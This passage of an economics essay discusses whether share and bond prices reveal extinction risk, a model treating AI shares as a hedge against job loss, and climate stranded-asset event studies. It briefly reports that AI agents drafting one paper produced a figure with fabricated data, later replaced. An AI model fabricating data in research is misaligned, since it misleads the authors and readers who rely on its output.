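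Bond yields can reveal changes in expectations that don't show up in share prices. In the example with γ at 0.5, the share index is the same before and after the news, but the real interest rate rises from 5% to 7%. Subtracting the 3% dividend yield from each gives growth rates of 2% and 4%. Someone who knew γ could then work out that the sum of time preference and the extinction hazard had risen from 4% to 5%, but not which of the two had changed. Gormsen and Lazarus's estimate of pure discounting in the United States did rise after 2020, but an ageing population or a change in the world's supply of savings could explain that as easily as a fear of extinction.

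### Why extinction lowers prices although nobody collects

People often say that markets ignore extinction because nobody would be around to collect on a correct forecast. The economist Alex Tabarrok makes a version of this argument about nuclear war in FEE's *Can You Short the Apocalypse?* (2017). An investor who expects IBM to do badly can sell IBM and buy something else. An investor who expects nuclear war has nothing else to buy, since bonds, land and perhaps cash would be as useless as shares. The investor could spend everything at once, but if the war never came, a lifetime's savings would have gone on a week of extravagance. Tabarrok concludes that people might as well trade as if they knew nothing about the risk, so he takes little comfort from calm markets.

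He is right that switching from one asset to another doesn't help, but prices can still respond to the risk. Most people can react to a danger without spending everything they own. Someone who learns of a 1% annual risk of catastrophe can save slightly less, and if millions of people want to do so, share prices must fall until people are willing to hold the existing shares.

Share prices can fall without a wave of selling. The economist Scott Sumner, replying to Tabarrok at Econlib (2017), argues that share prices move because people change how much they value shares relative to other assets, such as cash, and not because people sell. If every investor comes to think that next year's dividends are 1% less likely to arrive, they can all lower the price they would accept before anyone trades.

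A share pays only if people survive, so a lower probability of survival makes it worth less today, even if nobody could collect anything after extinction. A person would likewise pay less for a concert ticket if the concert might be cancelled. The objection that nobody could collect applies to a bet that pays out after extinction, which is worthless today because the winner would be dead.

A pessimist can gain from betting on catastrophe if they are paid up front. *You can't really bet on doom* describes such a bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky received $100, and if humanity survives until 2030, 13 years after the bet began, he must repay $200, adjusted for inflation. The bet is a loan at a real interest rate of about 5.5%, which partly reflects how likely the two men think humanity is to survive.

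None of this proves that investors take extinction into account. A pension fund or a hedge fund trader has little reason to, and the theory only gives the price people would pay if they acted on their beliefs. Small risks would be too small to see in share prices in any case. Sumner imagines an action that creates a 0.1% chance of nuclear war within a year. Although the action would be dreadful, shares would probably fall by less than 0.1%, which is less than they move on most days for no clear reason. The 25% fall in the earlier example is so large because the hazard in that example recurs every year forever.

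### The dispute over Berezin's advice

Investors had a practical argument about this in March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine. In a note titled *Rising Risk Of A Nuclear Apocalypse*, Peter Berezin, chief strategist at the investment research firm BCA Research, put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war within twelve months at 10%. He acknowledged a huge margin of error but still advised readers to stay optimistic about shares, Business Insider reported.

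Some news outlets took him to mean that shares would do well in a nuclear war. He denied this in eFinancialCareers' *Ex-Goldman Sachs economist* (2022), saying that no investment would help in a nuclear war because everything would lose its value. Investors could therefore prepare only for the 90% chance that there was no nuclear war, in which case he expected a panic, a fall in share prices and then a recovery.

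The economist Willem Buiter (2022) replied that markets might be in an "apocalypse-denial bubble". In his article, which Daily Maverick reprinted, he accepts that people have no need to worry about their portfolios when a missile is on its way, but he rejects the note's conclusion that investors should therefore largely ignore existential risk. A chance that there will be no dividends lowers the fair value of a share, even in years when no missile is launched.

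Suppose a share will be worth $100 in a year if there is no war and nothing if there is, and ignore interest. With a 10% chance of war, its fair price is $90. Investors who pay that price make 11% if there is no war. If the market has overlooked the danger and the price is $100, investors make nothing even if there is no war, though they have taken a 10% risk of losing everything. Buying because the bad case cannot be hedged is therefore a good idea only if other investors have already lowered the price to allow for it.

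Berezin has a point on the narrower question of what to own. A bond that pays $100 unless there is a war also has a fair price of $90 and returns 11% to survivors, so the chance of annihilation is no reason to prefer bonds to shares. Buiter himself writes that even the safest government debt would default.

Buiter argues that a person could profit by shorting shares if investors stopped denying the danger before the war began. In the example, the price would drop from $100 to $90 while everyone was still alive. He concedes that the danger might lessen at the same time, which would raise fair value and could cancel the gain. He asserts that investors had underestimated the danger but doesn't estimate what shares should have cost. The war didn't happen, but that doesn't show whether he was right, because even a correct 10% forecast would be followed by no war nine times out of ten.

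### What relative prices can show

Buiter and Berezin agree that extinction would destroy every asset equally. For that reason, as Andrews and Farboodi showed, its probability drops out of the ratio between two prices if both assets pay on the same date. Because the discount factor M is zero after extinction, the price of a payoff Y has only two parts:

V = (probability that M is above zero) × (average of M × Y in the futures where M is above zero)

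A second asset that pays on the same date has a different Y but the same first part. Dividing one price by the other cancels the first part, so if the ratio changes, investors must have revised their beliefs about futures in which money still has value.

Andrews and Farboodi add that M could also be zero because everyone already has everything they want, which would make an extra dollar worth nothing. If all prices fell together, the cause might therefore be fear of extinction or hope of unlimited plenty, and comparing two assets with the same payment date could not detect either one.

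The risk of a disaster with survivors can show in the differences between companies' share prices, because some companies would come through it better than others. Finer (2021), in *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?*, looked for such differences during the Cuban Missile Crisis. On the evening of 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. The American stock market fell 2.63% on the next trading day. Shares of companies based in the ten most populous urban areas, which the public and government planners saw as more likely targets, fell by a further 0.73 percentage points after allowing for the companies' industries and other characteristics. Among larger companies the gap was 0.99 points, and it narrowed as the crisis passed.

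By Andrews and Farboodi's reasoning, fear that everyone would die could not have caused that gap by itself. Investors must have been considering a war after which a factory in a small town would still have an owner. That fits a 1963 survey in which most respondents believed that the United States could recover from a nuclear war. Tabarrok's article quotes the observation that the S&P 500 barely changed over the thirteen days of the standoff. Finer's daily figures show that investors did react when the news came. Comparing only the first and last days hides this reaction because the Soviet Union had agreed to withdraw the missiles by the end.

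The market reacted in the right direction, but perhaps too weakly. Finer estimates from opinion polls and a list of earlier confrontations that a crisis of this kind would have a 9% chance of ending in nuclear war. A market fall of 2.63% fits that estimate only if investors minded risk much less than economists usually suppose. Otherwise, investors underreacted or the polls are a poor guide to what they believed. Chow and colleagues cite another study of the crisis, which compared American, Canadian and Mexican share prices and concluded that investors thought nuclear weapons were very unlikely to be used.

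### Payoffs at different dates

The price-ratio result does not hold for shares in companies that pay their owners at different times. If the extinction hazard is a constant δ per year, the probability that humanity survives for T years is e^(−δ × T). A hazard of 1% a year reduces the present value of a payoff due in 5 years by 4.9% and that of one due in 30 years by 25.9%, so the price of the later payoff falls by about 22% relative to the earlier one.

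Shares in a company whose profits lie decades ahead should therefore fall further than shares in one that pays out most of its value soon. Gormsen and Lazarus sorted companies by how far in the future they were likely to pay shareholders, and found that payments at the two ends of the range were more than 20 years apart on average. On that estimate, a lasting rise of one percentage point in the extinction hazard would take roughly an additional 20% off the value of the companies with distant payments.

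Such a gap would be large enough to see, but a rise in ordinary impatience or a shortage of savings would produce the same gap. AI news also changes the profits investors expect. Investors who expect AI to advance quickly may pay more for companies that would earn most of their profits in the 2040s by selling AI, and less for companies with similarly distant profits that AI would replace by then. To attribute a fall in the price of shares with distant profits to extinction risk, a researcher would first have to find companies whose distant profits don't depend on how AI turns out.

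## The view that AI shares are bought as insurance

A translator who expects AI to take her job could buy shares in an AI chip maker. If AI takes over translation, she will lose her income, but her shares will probably have risen. She might accept a low average return on them for that reason, much as people accept that fire insurance loses them money in most years. An investment that gains when its owner loses elsewhere is called a hedge. If many investors think like the translator, AI shares will be expensive partly because investors fear losing income to AI.

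*Hedging the Singularity* (2026), by the US Federal Reserve Board economist Andrew Chen, builds a model of share prices on this idea. AI agents wrote most of the paper from his outline. The underlying theory comes from a 2012 model by the economists Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas, in which investors lose income to innovators whose companies do not exist yet.

### The household and the singularity

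The model has two groups. A typical household owns listed shares and sets their prices by what it is willing to pay. AI owners, such as founders and early investors, hold stakes in private AI companies. Total consumption grows by 2% a year until a "singularity", which here means a sudden jump in AI productivity. A singularity has probability p of arriving in any year and can happen more than once.

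In the main example, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it. The household then consumes 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as much as before, a loss of 25%.

AI companies pay 15% of all listed companies' dividends at first. The singularity lifts their share to 32% and raises total dividends by 50%, so AI dividends become 3.2 times as large and other companies' dividends 1.2 times as large. In all other years, both grow at 2%.

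The result depends on incomplete markets, meaning that people cannot buy protection against some of the risks they face. The household cannot buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that do not exist yet, and it cannot insure its wages, so listed AI shares are the best substitute it can get. If it could do these things, its consumption would rise with everyone else's and it would have little to fear from a singularity.

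Small investors have some access to private AI companies. One venture fund with large AI holdings has a minimum investment of $10. The personal finance blogger behind Financial Samurai put $150,000 into it to be "hedged", although no fund insures the salary of a particular kind of worker, such as a translator.

### From fear to a price-dividend ratio

Chen sets risk aversion at 4, so an extra dollar is worth (1/0.75)^4, or about 3.16, times as much to the household after a singularity as before it. The household would therefore pay extra for a payoff that arrives after a singularity.

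Suppose a share always costs v times its dividend. Next year its owner will have a dividend and a share worth v times that dividend. If A is today's value of next year's dividend, for each dollar of dividend now, then v = A × (v + 1), which gives

price / dividend = A / (1 − A)

A = 0.905 × [(1 − p) + p × (1 − ξ) × 3.16 × G]

The 0.905 combines impatience with the effects of ordinary growth. ξ is the probability that a singularity kills everyone, and G is the factor by which a singularity multiplies the dividend. For non-AI shares, G is 1.2. With p at 1% and no extinction, A is 0.930 and the shares cost 13.3 times their dividends.

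For AI shares the same formula gives a price of about 76 times dividends, which is far too high. The formula assumes that AI dividends more than triple at every singularity, but companies that already pay 32% of all dividends cannot keep more than tripling them. Chen therefore also calculates exact figures, one singularity at a time, and gets a ratio of 26.5 for AI shares. This can be checked against the whole market, which has a G of 1.5 and so costs 15.25 times its dividends. Non-AI companies pay 85% of those dividends and their shares cost 13.26 times what they pay, which accounts for 11.27 of the 15.25. The remaining 3.98 is the price of the AI companies' 15%, and 3.98 / 0.15 is 26.5.

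| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | Price-dividend ratio, AI shares | Price-dividend ratio, other shares | AI ratio divided by other ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

A 1% annual chance of a singularity is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as others, relative to dividends. Part of the difference reflects hope that AI dividends would rise faster. If an extra dollar were worth no more after a singularity than before it, AI shares would still cost 1.2 times as much as others. The household's fear of losing a quarter of its consumption accounts for the rest. If the household could hedge completely, the ratio would drop to about 1.04.

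Investors' fear of a singularity raises the price of non-AI shares too, since their dividends also grow if one occurs. With no chance of a singularity, every share in the model costs 9.5 times its dividend. A 1% chance raises the whole market to 15.25 times dividends, an increase of about 60%. Investors who fear displacement therefore push the index up in this model, contrary to the view that a calm market means investors expect no upheaval.

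### Extinction and the valuation gap

Proposition 2 of the paper is that extinction risk narrows the gap between AI shares and others. Insurance is worth less if some of the disasters it covers would also kill the policyholder. In the table, when a fifth of singularities kill everyone, the ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.7.

Extinction itself narrows the gap very little. If singularities have a 1% chance each year and a fifth of them are fatal, the chance of one with survivors is 0.8%. The table gives a ratio of 1.7 for this case, and the same ratio for a 0.8% chance with no extinction. The gap narrows because AI shares have fewer chances to pay out. If the chance of a survivable singularity stayed at 1% and a separate 0.2% annual chance of extinction were added, the ratio would fall only from 2.00 to 1.97. That is close to Andrews and Farboodi's result that the probability of extinction drops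 out of the ratio between two prices. A narrower gap could therefore mean that investors expect more singularities to be fatal, or just that they expect fewer singularities.

### How well the model holds up

Chen gave the AI agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a page-and-a-half outline and 25 tests. Some agents wrote and revised the paper while others checked it. He picked the best of five drafts, had the agents keep revising and checking it until he gave up with two tests still failing, and corrected a handful of errors by hand. Early versions contained a figure with fabricated data, which later rounds replaced.

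The pricing formula and the exact values in the table are right, given the assumptions. Other parts are weaker, including Proposition 3, under which a household that cannot hedge may want to block AI even when AI would probably benefit it. In the example, the household gives up 1% of its consumption forever to stop AI, although 70% of non-fatal singularities would raise its share of consumption. Chen concedes in the preface that the proposition is wrong as written and holds only without extinction risk. The agents gave extinction a utility of zero, but every level of consumption in this model has a utility below zero, so extinction counts as better than any level of consumption.

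The model also has an accounting problem, because listed dividends add up to everything the economy consumes, which leaves nothing to pay wages or the owners of private AI companies. Yet lost wages and private AI profits are the reason the household needs a hedge. The 50% fall in its share is assumed rather than derived from what the household earns and owns.

In a more extreme example, the economy grows tenfold while the household's share of it falls by 95%, and the price of AI shares becomes infinite. The paper attributes this to an extra dollar being worth 160,000 times as much to the household, but that figure leaves out the economy's growth. With growth included, the household's consumption falls by half, so an extra dollar is worth 16 times as much. The price is still infinite, but that is better evidence that the formula has broken down than that the hedge is infinitely valuable.

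The main example also conflicts with ordinary facts about markets. With p at 1%, its assumptions imply a safe real interest rate of about 10.4%, whereas Halperin put the actual 30-year rate at 2.75%. Shares as a whole would earn 9.2% a year on average, less than safe bonds, because every share in this model is insurance. Real investors usually demand a higher return from shares than from bonds because shares tend to fall in recessions, which Chen's model doesn't include. The numbers show that a small chance of displacement could greatly affect AI share prices, but they don't estimate the actual effect.

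### Expected profits as a plainer explanation

Most people would say that AI shares are expensive because investors expect AI companies to make a lot of money. The model excludes this explanation by assuming that AI dividends grow no faster than others unless there is a singularity. Without that assumption, expected dividend growth alone can produce the same valuations. If AI dividends grew seven percentage points a year faster than others for 20 years, and then at the same rate as others, AI shares would cost twice as much as other shares relative to dividends, even if there were no singularity and investors didn't fear one.

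Chen points out that the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, and accepts that part of this reflects higher earnings. The comparison also fits poorly with the insurance view, because a hedge should do badly while nothing goes wrong. With p at 1%, AI shares in the model earn 5.8% in a year without a singularity, while other shares earn 9.7%. Under this view, technology shares could have beaten the market for a decade only if investors were becoming steadily more afraid, or if profits kept turning out better than expected, which would explain the gains without any hedging.

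### Firms that invest in AI move more with the market

A good hedge against hard times should hold its value when the market falls. In *Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2023) found that investing in AI has tended to make companies' shares more sensitive to the market. They used résumés to measure the proportion of workers with AI skills at 846 American companies outside the technology sector, and compared the growth in that proportion from 2010 to 2018 with the change in each company's market beta (the b in the event-study equation).

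If a company's AI hiring was one standard deviation higher, about a quarter of a percentage point of its workforce, its beta rose by 0.05 relative to other companies'. Robotics and other information technology had no such effect. Babina and colleagues think AI gives companies the option to launch new products, which is worth most in a boom. In line with that, the increase in beta was 0.08 on days when the market did well and 0.04 on days when it did badly. The increase was also larger on days with a lot of AI news.

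This counts against AI shares as insurance for an ordinary recession, when a worker could lose her job while her AI shares fall further than the rest of the market. Investors would want a higher return to make up for that, but only slightly higher. If they demand six percentage points a year more from the market than from a safe asset, an extra 0.05 of beta raises the return they demand by 0.3 points a year.

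The high beta counts for much less against Chen's model, which predicts one. In his singularity, the market rises by about half and AI shares more than double, while the household gets poorer. A share can follow the market closely and still be a good hedge if the market booms when wages collapse. Both explanations predict larger betas on good days and on AI-news days. The sample also leaves out Nvidia and every other technology company, and it ends in 2018, so it is weak evidence about the shares people would buy today as a hedge against AI.

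Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about diversification* (2026) suggests that people will want safer portfolios and demand a higher return from shares because so much of the market depends on one technology. This holds even though AI's effects on their portfolios and on their future earnings may partly offset each other. Fear would therefore lower share prices, whereas Chen's household would raise them.

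### Who buys AI shares

Brokerage records matched to occupations would be better evidence than prices on whether people buy AI shares as insurance. If they do, a paralegal should hold more of these shares than a plumber with the same income, wealth and enthusiasm for technology, and should buy more when a new model threatens legal work. The plumber would have just as much reason to own them if people bought them for expected profits.

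Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. But worried workers don't seem to be building up savings. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations*, based on surveys from December 2024 and December 2025, found that workers who feared losing their job to AI were about eight percentage points more likely than similar workers to expect to save a smaller share of their pay. Some may already have been short of money. The survey did not ask whether they would move existing savings into AI shares, but people with little to invest can't do much to raise share prices.

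Shares may also be a poor investment for these workers. *Life Cycle Portfolio Choice with Human Capital and Social Security* (Scott, Shoven and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that lower earners' pay moves more closely with the stock market, so their wages and shares tend to fall together.

Many people own AI shares without having chosen them. The ten largest mutual funds in American workplace pension plans hold an average of 38% of their assets in technology and communications, according to *AI's entry-level hiring nightmare is another gift to boomers' retirement plans* (Gioino, 2026). A worker in such a fund has a partial hedge even if she has never thought about AI. The value of American households' shares rose by $10.31 trillion in 2025 to $67.77 trillion, according to *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (Axios, 2026). This doesn't show that households are buying protection,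 because rising prices would increase the value of their shares even if they bought no more.

Policy changes could help show whether people buy AI shares out of fear or hope. In Chen's model, the government can tax AI owners after a singularity and give the money to the household. With a 30% tax, of which 15% is wasted, the singularity leaves the household about 11% better off instead of 25% worse off. The price-to-dividend ratio of AI shares is then only about 1.1 times that of other shares, down from 2.0 times. A real tax on AI companies would also cut their profits, so a fall in their share prices would not show why people had bought them. Generous wage insurance funded by a general sales tax would be a cleaner test, because it would remove much of the reason to hedge while having little effect on AI profits. A clear fall in AI share prices on the news would then be good evidence that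 people had been buying them out of fear.

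## The view that the evidence lies between sectors, as in climate finance

A stock index combines the companies that a change would hurt with those it would help, so it can stay level even when both groups' share prices move a lot. Comparing sectors might therefore reveal more about investors' fears of AI. Economists have taken this approach to climate change for more than a decade, studying the shares of oil, coal and electricity companies to learn whether investors expect governments to restrict fossil fuels.

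### Stranded assets and the carbon budget

A stranded asset is one that loses its value early because policy, technology or demand has changed. A coal-fired power station built to run for 40 years becomes stranded if a law closes it after 20. Von Dulong, Gard-Murray and colleagues point out in *Climate Policy Shouldn't Ignore Asset Stranding* that most fossil-fuel reserves must stay in the ground if governments are to meet their climate goals. The threatened assets are valuable enough that stranding them could endanger the financial system.

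The reasoning starts from a carbon budget, which is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit. Griffin, Jaffe and colleagues (2015), in *Science and the stock market*, give figures from 2013. Listed coal, oil and gas companies held reserves that would release 1,541 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. For an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C, their customers could burn only 269 billion tonnes' worth. The unburnable share is therefore

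1 − 269 / 1,541 = 0.825

or more than four-fifths of the reserves. For an 80% chance of staying below 2°C, the budget shrinks to 225 billion tonnes and the unburnable share rises to 85%. Coal makes up much of this. A separate estimate puts the unburnable share at 33% for oil and 49% for gas.

Analysts at the bank HSBC calculated that unburnable reserves and lower fuel prices put at risk 40% to 60% of the market value of the 200 largest energy companies, which were together worth about $4 trillion. Some commentators began to talk about a "carbon bubble", meaning that investors were paying for fuel nobody would be allowed to burn.

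A company that cannot sell half its reserves loses less than half its value, because it would have sold that half last and investors discount later profits more heavily. Suppose an oil company will earn the same profit every year for 40 years, and investors discount those profits at 8% a year. A rule that keeps the second half of its oil in the ground costs the company the last 20 years of profits but only 17.7% of its present value.

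Such a loss is hard to see in a stock index. If energy companies make up 5% of an index and lose 20% of their value, the index falls by 1%, which might happen on an ordinary day. Makers of wind turbines and electrical equipment would probably gain at the same time. *Transition risks and market failure* (Thomä and Chenet, 2016) observes that climate change itself will hurt almost everyone to some degree, but the costs of moving away from fossil fuels are likely to fall on a few industries, or even a few companies within them.

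### Oil shares and unburnable carbon

On 29 April 2009 the BBC reported on two papers in the journal *Nature*. One calculated that people could burn less than half of the world's proved, economically recoverable fossil fuel reserves between 2007 and 2050 if warming was to stay below 2°C. Griffin and colleagues looked at the shares of the 63 largest American oil and gas companies over the three days around publication. After subtracting the returns that normally go with movements in the market, the oil price and two other common influences, they found that the shares fell by 1.5% to 2%, a loss of about $16.5 billion.

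Newspapers began covering the subject three years later, and many of their stories predicted ruin for the industry. Griffin and colleagues found that oil shares fell by an average of 0.02% around these stories, which is indistinguishable from zero, and then fell very slightly further over the next two weeks.

The 2009 result is weaker than it looks. All 63 companies were reacting to the same news on the same days. When Griffin and colleagues adjusted for this in the strictest way, none of their results on unburnable carbon remained statistically significant, though the 2009 result remained significant under milder adjustments. They also found no fall in the shares of 29 American coal companies, even though a carbon budget would strand more coal than oil. They suggest that investors had lowered their valuations of coal companies long before, because American clean-air laws go back to 1970.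 This may be right, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the result.

The benchmark problem arises here too. If fear of climate policy also lowered the oil price, subtracting the oil price's usual effect on the shares removed part of the reaction from the estimate.

### What a small reaction can mean

Even if the fall was real and the *Nature* papers caused it, it was tiny compared with HSBC's 40% to 60%. A share should fall only by roughly the increase in the probability of a bad event, multiplied by the loss if it happens. If the news makes investors in the oil company with 40 years of profits think a rule against pumping the second half of its oil is ten percentage points more likely, the share should fall by a tenth of 17.7%, or about 1.8%.

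The share would also fall by 1.8% if investors were certain that the rule was coming but expected the government to repay nine-tenths of the loss. It would fall by a similar amount, 1.7%, if they learned that all production must stop after year 36, because only the last four years of profits would disappear. Or the loss may be both certain and close, but the price reflects only a tenth of it because investors have not been paying attention.

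Griffin and colleagues favour explanations in which investors understood the problem and had reasons to stay calm. Carbon capture might let companies keep selling fuel, and governments might help pay for it. Canadian public money was due to cover more than half the cost of a $1.35 billion project to store carbon from oil sands. The International Energy Agency expected oil demand to grow from 90 million barrels a day in 2013 to 104 million in 2040. Investors could also reasonably put little weight on policies more than 20 or 30 years away.

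Inattention is harder to dismiss than it appears from this list. None of the 63 companies mentioned unburnable carbon in its official filings, and investors have overlooked an article in *Nature* before. In November 1997 the journal described a possible cancer treatment from EntreMed, whose shares rose by about $3. The following May the *New York Times* ran a story with much the same information, and the shares jumped from about $12 to $52. If oil investors had simply missed the 2009 papers, the press campaign of 2012 and 2013 should have caused a similar downward correction. It did not, which is moderately good evidence against inattention, although investors can ignore newspapers too.

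### How the lignite study separates two explanations

A single small reaction fits all four explanations, but a series of related announcements can rule some of them out. *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors' Expectations* (Sen and von Schickfus, 2019) examines such a series in Germany about lignite, or brown coal. Lignite is so expensive to transport that power stations burn it next to the mine. Closing the power station therefore strands the mine too.

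In March 2015 the German economy ministry proposed charging power stations over 20 years old up to €20 for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted above a set allowance. Sen and von Schickfus estimate that the levy would have cut the profits of the electricity company RWE by up to 18%. Unions and industry protested, and in July the government replaced the levy with a plan to pay owners €1.61 billion to take some lignite plants out of normal use and later close them. In August and September, news came out that these payments might break European Union rules on state aid.

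Investors with different beliefs should have reacted differently to these stages. The last two rows of the table give the average abnormal returns that Sen and von Schickfus measured over the five days around each announcement.

| Investors' belief before the levy | Levy proposed | Payment offered | Payment in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do not care about stranding at all | No change | No change | No change |
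| They had ignored stranding but react to policy | Fall | Rise | Fall |
| They had expected a loss but no payment | No change | Rise | Fall |
| They had expected a loss and a payment | No change | No change | Fall |
| **Result for RWE** | +1.2% | −0.7% | −10.2% |
| **Result for E.ON, another electricity company** | +1.1% | −1.9% | −7.2% |

Only the returns in the last column are statistically significant. This pattern fits investors who had expected compensation all along, but not inattentive investors, who would not have reacted to the state-aid rules either.

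Shareholders in the companies that would have to pay the levy hardly reacted to it, but this would mean little if they had already known about it. Sen and von Schickfus therefore looked at electricity futures, which are contracts to deliver power at a later date. Trading in these contracts jumped when the first news of the levy came out, so the levy had evidently surprised electricity traders.

The method is better than this particular result. RWE published disappointing earnings the day before the August news, and its fall in August is only just significant after a correction for them. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on a few days in September, when RWE lost 15% and E.ON 22%. If lignite explained those losses, RWE should have fallen more than E.ON, because old lignite plants made up 31% of its generating capacity and only 8% of E.ON's, and E.ON did not own the mines. On the same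 days, German media reported that the electricity companies had saved too little to close their nuclear plants. Sen and von Schickfus answer that shares in EnBW, which had nuclear plants but no affected lignite, did not fall significantly. But EnBW's share price is a weak check, because public bodies own nearly all of the company and few of its shares are traded.

Alternatively, investors may have thought that parliament would never pass the levy, in which case they had no reason to sell in March or buy in July. The sequence distinguishes inattention from expected compensation, but not expected compensation from doubt that the levy would pass.

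### Elections and a climate law

Concrete political news has generally moved share prices more than distant targets have. According to research that Sen and von Schickfus cite, the Paris Agreement of December 2015 raised the value of renewable energy companies but had no significant effect on fossil-fuel companies.

Donald Trump's election in November 2016 was a larger surprise, since a betting exchange had given Hillary Clinton an 83% chance on the day. Trump had promised to leave the Paris Agreement and scrap limits on emissions from power stations. *Investor Rewards to Climate Responsibility* (Ramelli, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) found that shares in companies with high emissions rose relative to others, as one would expect, but that companies with good plans for a low-carbon economy also gained. Shares in those companies beat shares in otherwise similar ones by 0.44 percentage points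 on the first day and by 1.39 points over three days. The gap was no longer significant after ten days, but another opened in December, when Trump chose an opponent of climate rules to run the Environmental Protection Agency, and reached 1.07 points over ten days.

Ramelli and colleagues explain this as a "boomerang", in which investors expected a few years of lax policy to provoke much stricter rules afterwards. Financial analysts raised their 2017 and 2018 earnings forecasts for high emitters but not for companies with good climate plans, so the gains in those companies' shares probably came from hopes for later years. Those gains were also concentrated in shares that long-term investors held.

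The 2020 election was a partial check. Trump did better than expected, and climate-responsible shares did poorly while the result was in doubt. They rose from Monday 9 November, after the television networks called the election for Joe Biden. But Pfizer also announced on 9 November that its COVID-19 vaccine worked, which moved shares in many industries, so the rise is a noisy test of climate policy.

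The cleanest evidence comes from the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, a US law that offered perhaps $1 trillion in support for clean energy over ten years. On 14 July, Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote the Democrats needed, refused to back any new climate spending. On 27 July he announced a surprise deal. The chance of a climate law dropped to almost nothing and then jumped to near certainty, both times after the stock market closed.

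Bauer, Offner and Rudebusch (2023), in *The Effect of U.S. Climate Policy on Financial Markets*, compared "brown" shares, in companies that depend on fossil fuels, with "green" ones. Brown shares did better than green ones by 3% to 7% after Manchin's refusal, depending on which shares they compared, and worse by 4% to 10% after the deal.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of what investors had expected. The deal raised the probability of a law from about zero to about one, so the second reaction measures the law's full effect on the gap between the two groups. The earlier refusal removed only the probability investors had previously given to a law. Dividing the first reaction by the second (3 by 4, or 7 by 10) suggests that this probability was about 70% to 75%, if the bill that failed and the bill that passed were worth the same to investors. The same calculation cannot be done for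 the *Nature* papers, because nobody knows how far they changed expectations.

Even the full effect was far smaller than HSBC's figures, and Bauer and colleagues found no sign of financial stress. They take this as evidence that the risk from climate policy may be manageable. But the law mainly subsidised clean energy and did not cap fossil fuels, so the market's reaction to it is weak evidence of how investors would react to a cap.

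Emissions did not reliably predict which industries would gain. Electricity companies burn a lot of fossil fuel, yet their shares rose strongly on news of the deal because the law would subsidise their new plants. Bauer and colleagues conclude that researchers need data on individual companies and assets. Ramelli and colleagues had found something similar for the 2016 election. The day after the vote, a quarter of energy companies gained more than 3.3% relative to the market, while another quarter fell relative to it.

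### Gradual repricing and the carbon premium

An event study misses what investors learn slowly. *Carbon Stock Devaluation* compares share prices with book value, which is roughly what a company's assets are worth in its accounts. Before 2011, high-emission and low-emission companies had almost the same ratio of price to book value. By 2018 the ratio was about 2 points lower for high emitters, against an average of 4.1 for all companies. Investors may have been gradually pricing in stranded assets. Other changes in those years could also have widened the gap, such as cheaper oil and the rise of technology companies, most of which have low emissions.

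If investors see carbon as a risk, they should demand a higher return for owning high emitters. Bolton and Kacperczyk (2019), in *Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?*, found that American companies with higher total emissions had higher stock returns, and that neither surprising profits nor other known risks could explain the difference. They read this as evidence that investors already demand compensation for carbon risk.

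Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal question the finding. They found that stock returns were related to emissions that data companies had estimated, but not to emissions that the polluters had disclosed. These estimates depend heavily on a company's size and sales, so the "carbon premium" might be a reward for growing sales. The researchers also found no premium when they divided emissions by company size.

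Investors' fear is hard to measure from past returns. Suppose a company earns $10 a year forever and its shares cost $100, a return of 10% a year. If investors become worried and demand 12.5%, the price drops to $80. Existing shareholders lose 20%, while those who buy at the new price earn 12.5% a year. Fear therefore lowers returns while it is spreading and raises them once it stops growing, so the average return over a decade depends on when the decade began.

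Researchers can avoid part of this problem by using news. According to Shen (2026), Faccini and colleagues separated climate news into several subjects and found that exposure to news about climate policy was a priced risk. Shen's *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* applies a similar method to AI.

### Whether investors misprice climate risk

Thomä and Chenet give several reasons why investors might get climate policy wrong. Many financial models assume that surprises are equally likely in both directions. But if the world is heading for 5°C of warming and governments have promised to limit it to 2°C, most surprises are likely to be stricter policies, which would hurt the owners of fossil fuels. Investors also have no earlier transition to learn from, and more than 100 published scenarios to consider, each with a different mix of fuels and technologies.

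Fund managers have different incentives from their clients. A manager paid on this year's results can ignore a loss 20 years away, because the clients will bear it. A manager also risks less by following other managers, because being wrong with everyone else damages a career less than being wrong alone.

Thomä and Chenet acknowledge that none of this proves a mispricing. Their argument gives good reasons to doubt that the market price is right, but it doesn't estimate the error. It also applies less to long-term investors, who, the 2016 election suggests, pay attention to policy far in the future.

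The economists Wolfram Schlenker and Charles Taylor found evidence on the other side in weather futures, whose payoffs depend on the temperature in a particular place. Prices had tracked the warming that climate models projected, so traders with money at stake were taking climate science into account. But a weather contract pays out soon and depends only on measured temperature. The same traders could price it correctly and still be bad at predicting what a parliament will do in 2040, which the value of a coal mine depends on.

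### Which assets AI could strand

Rapid AI progress would strand different assets than a slowdown would. Software firms, legal publishers and call centres rely on code, customer contracts and trained staff, which would lose value if customers could get the same result from a general-purpose AI model.

A slowdown could strand chip factories, data centres and the power stations that supply them. If a law limited the training of large models, some of these facilities would stand idle while their owners were still repaying the loans used to build them.

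The AI counterpart of a brown-minus-green comparison is therefore the return on chipmakers and data centres minus the return on software firms. The reasoning so far gives a different combination of movements for each kind of news:

| News | Chipmakers and data centres | Software firms that AI could replace |
|---|---|---|
| AI progresses faster than expected | Rise | Fall |
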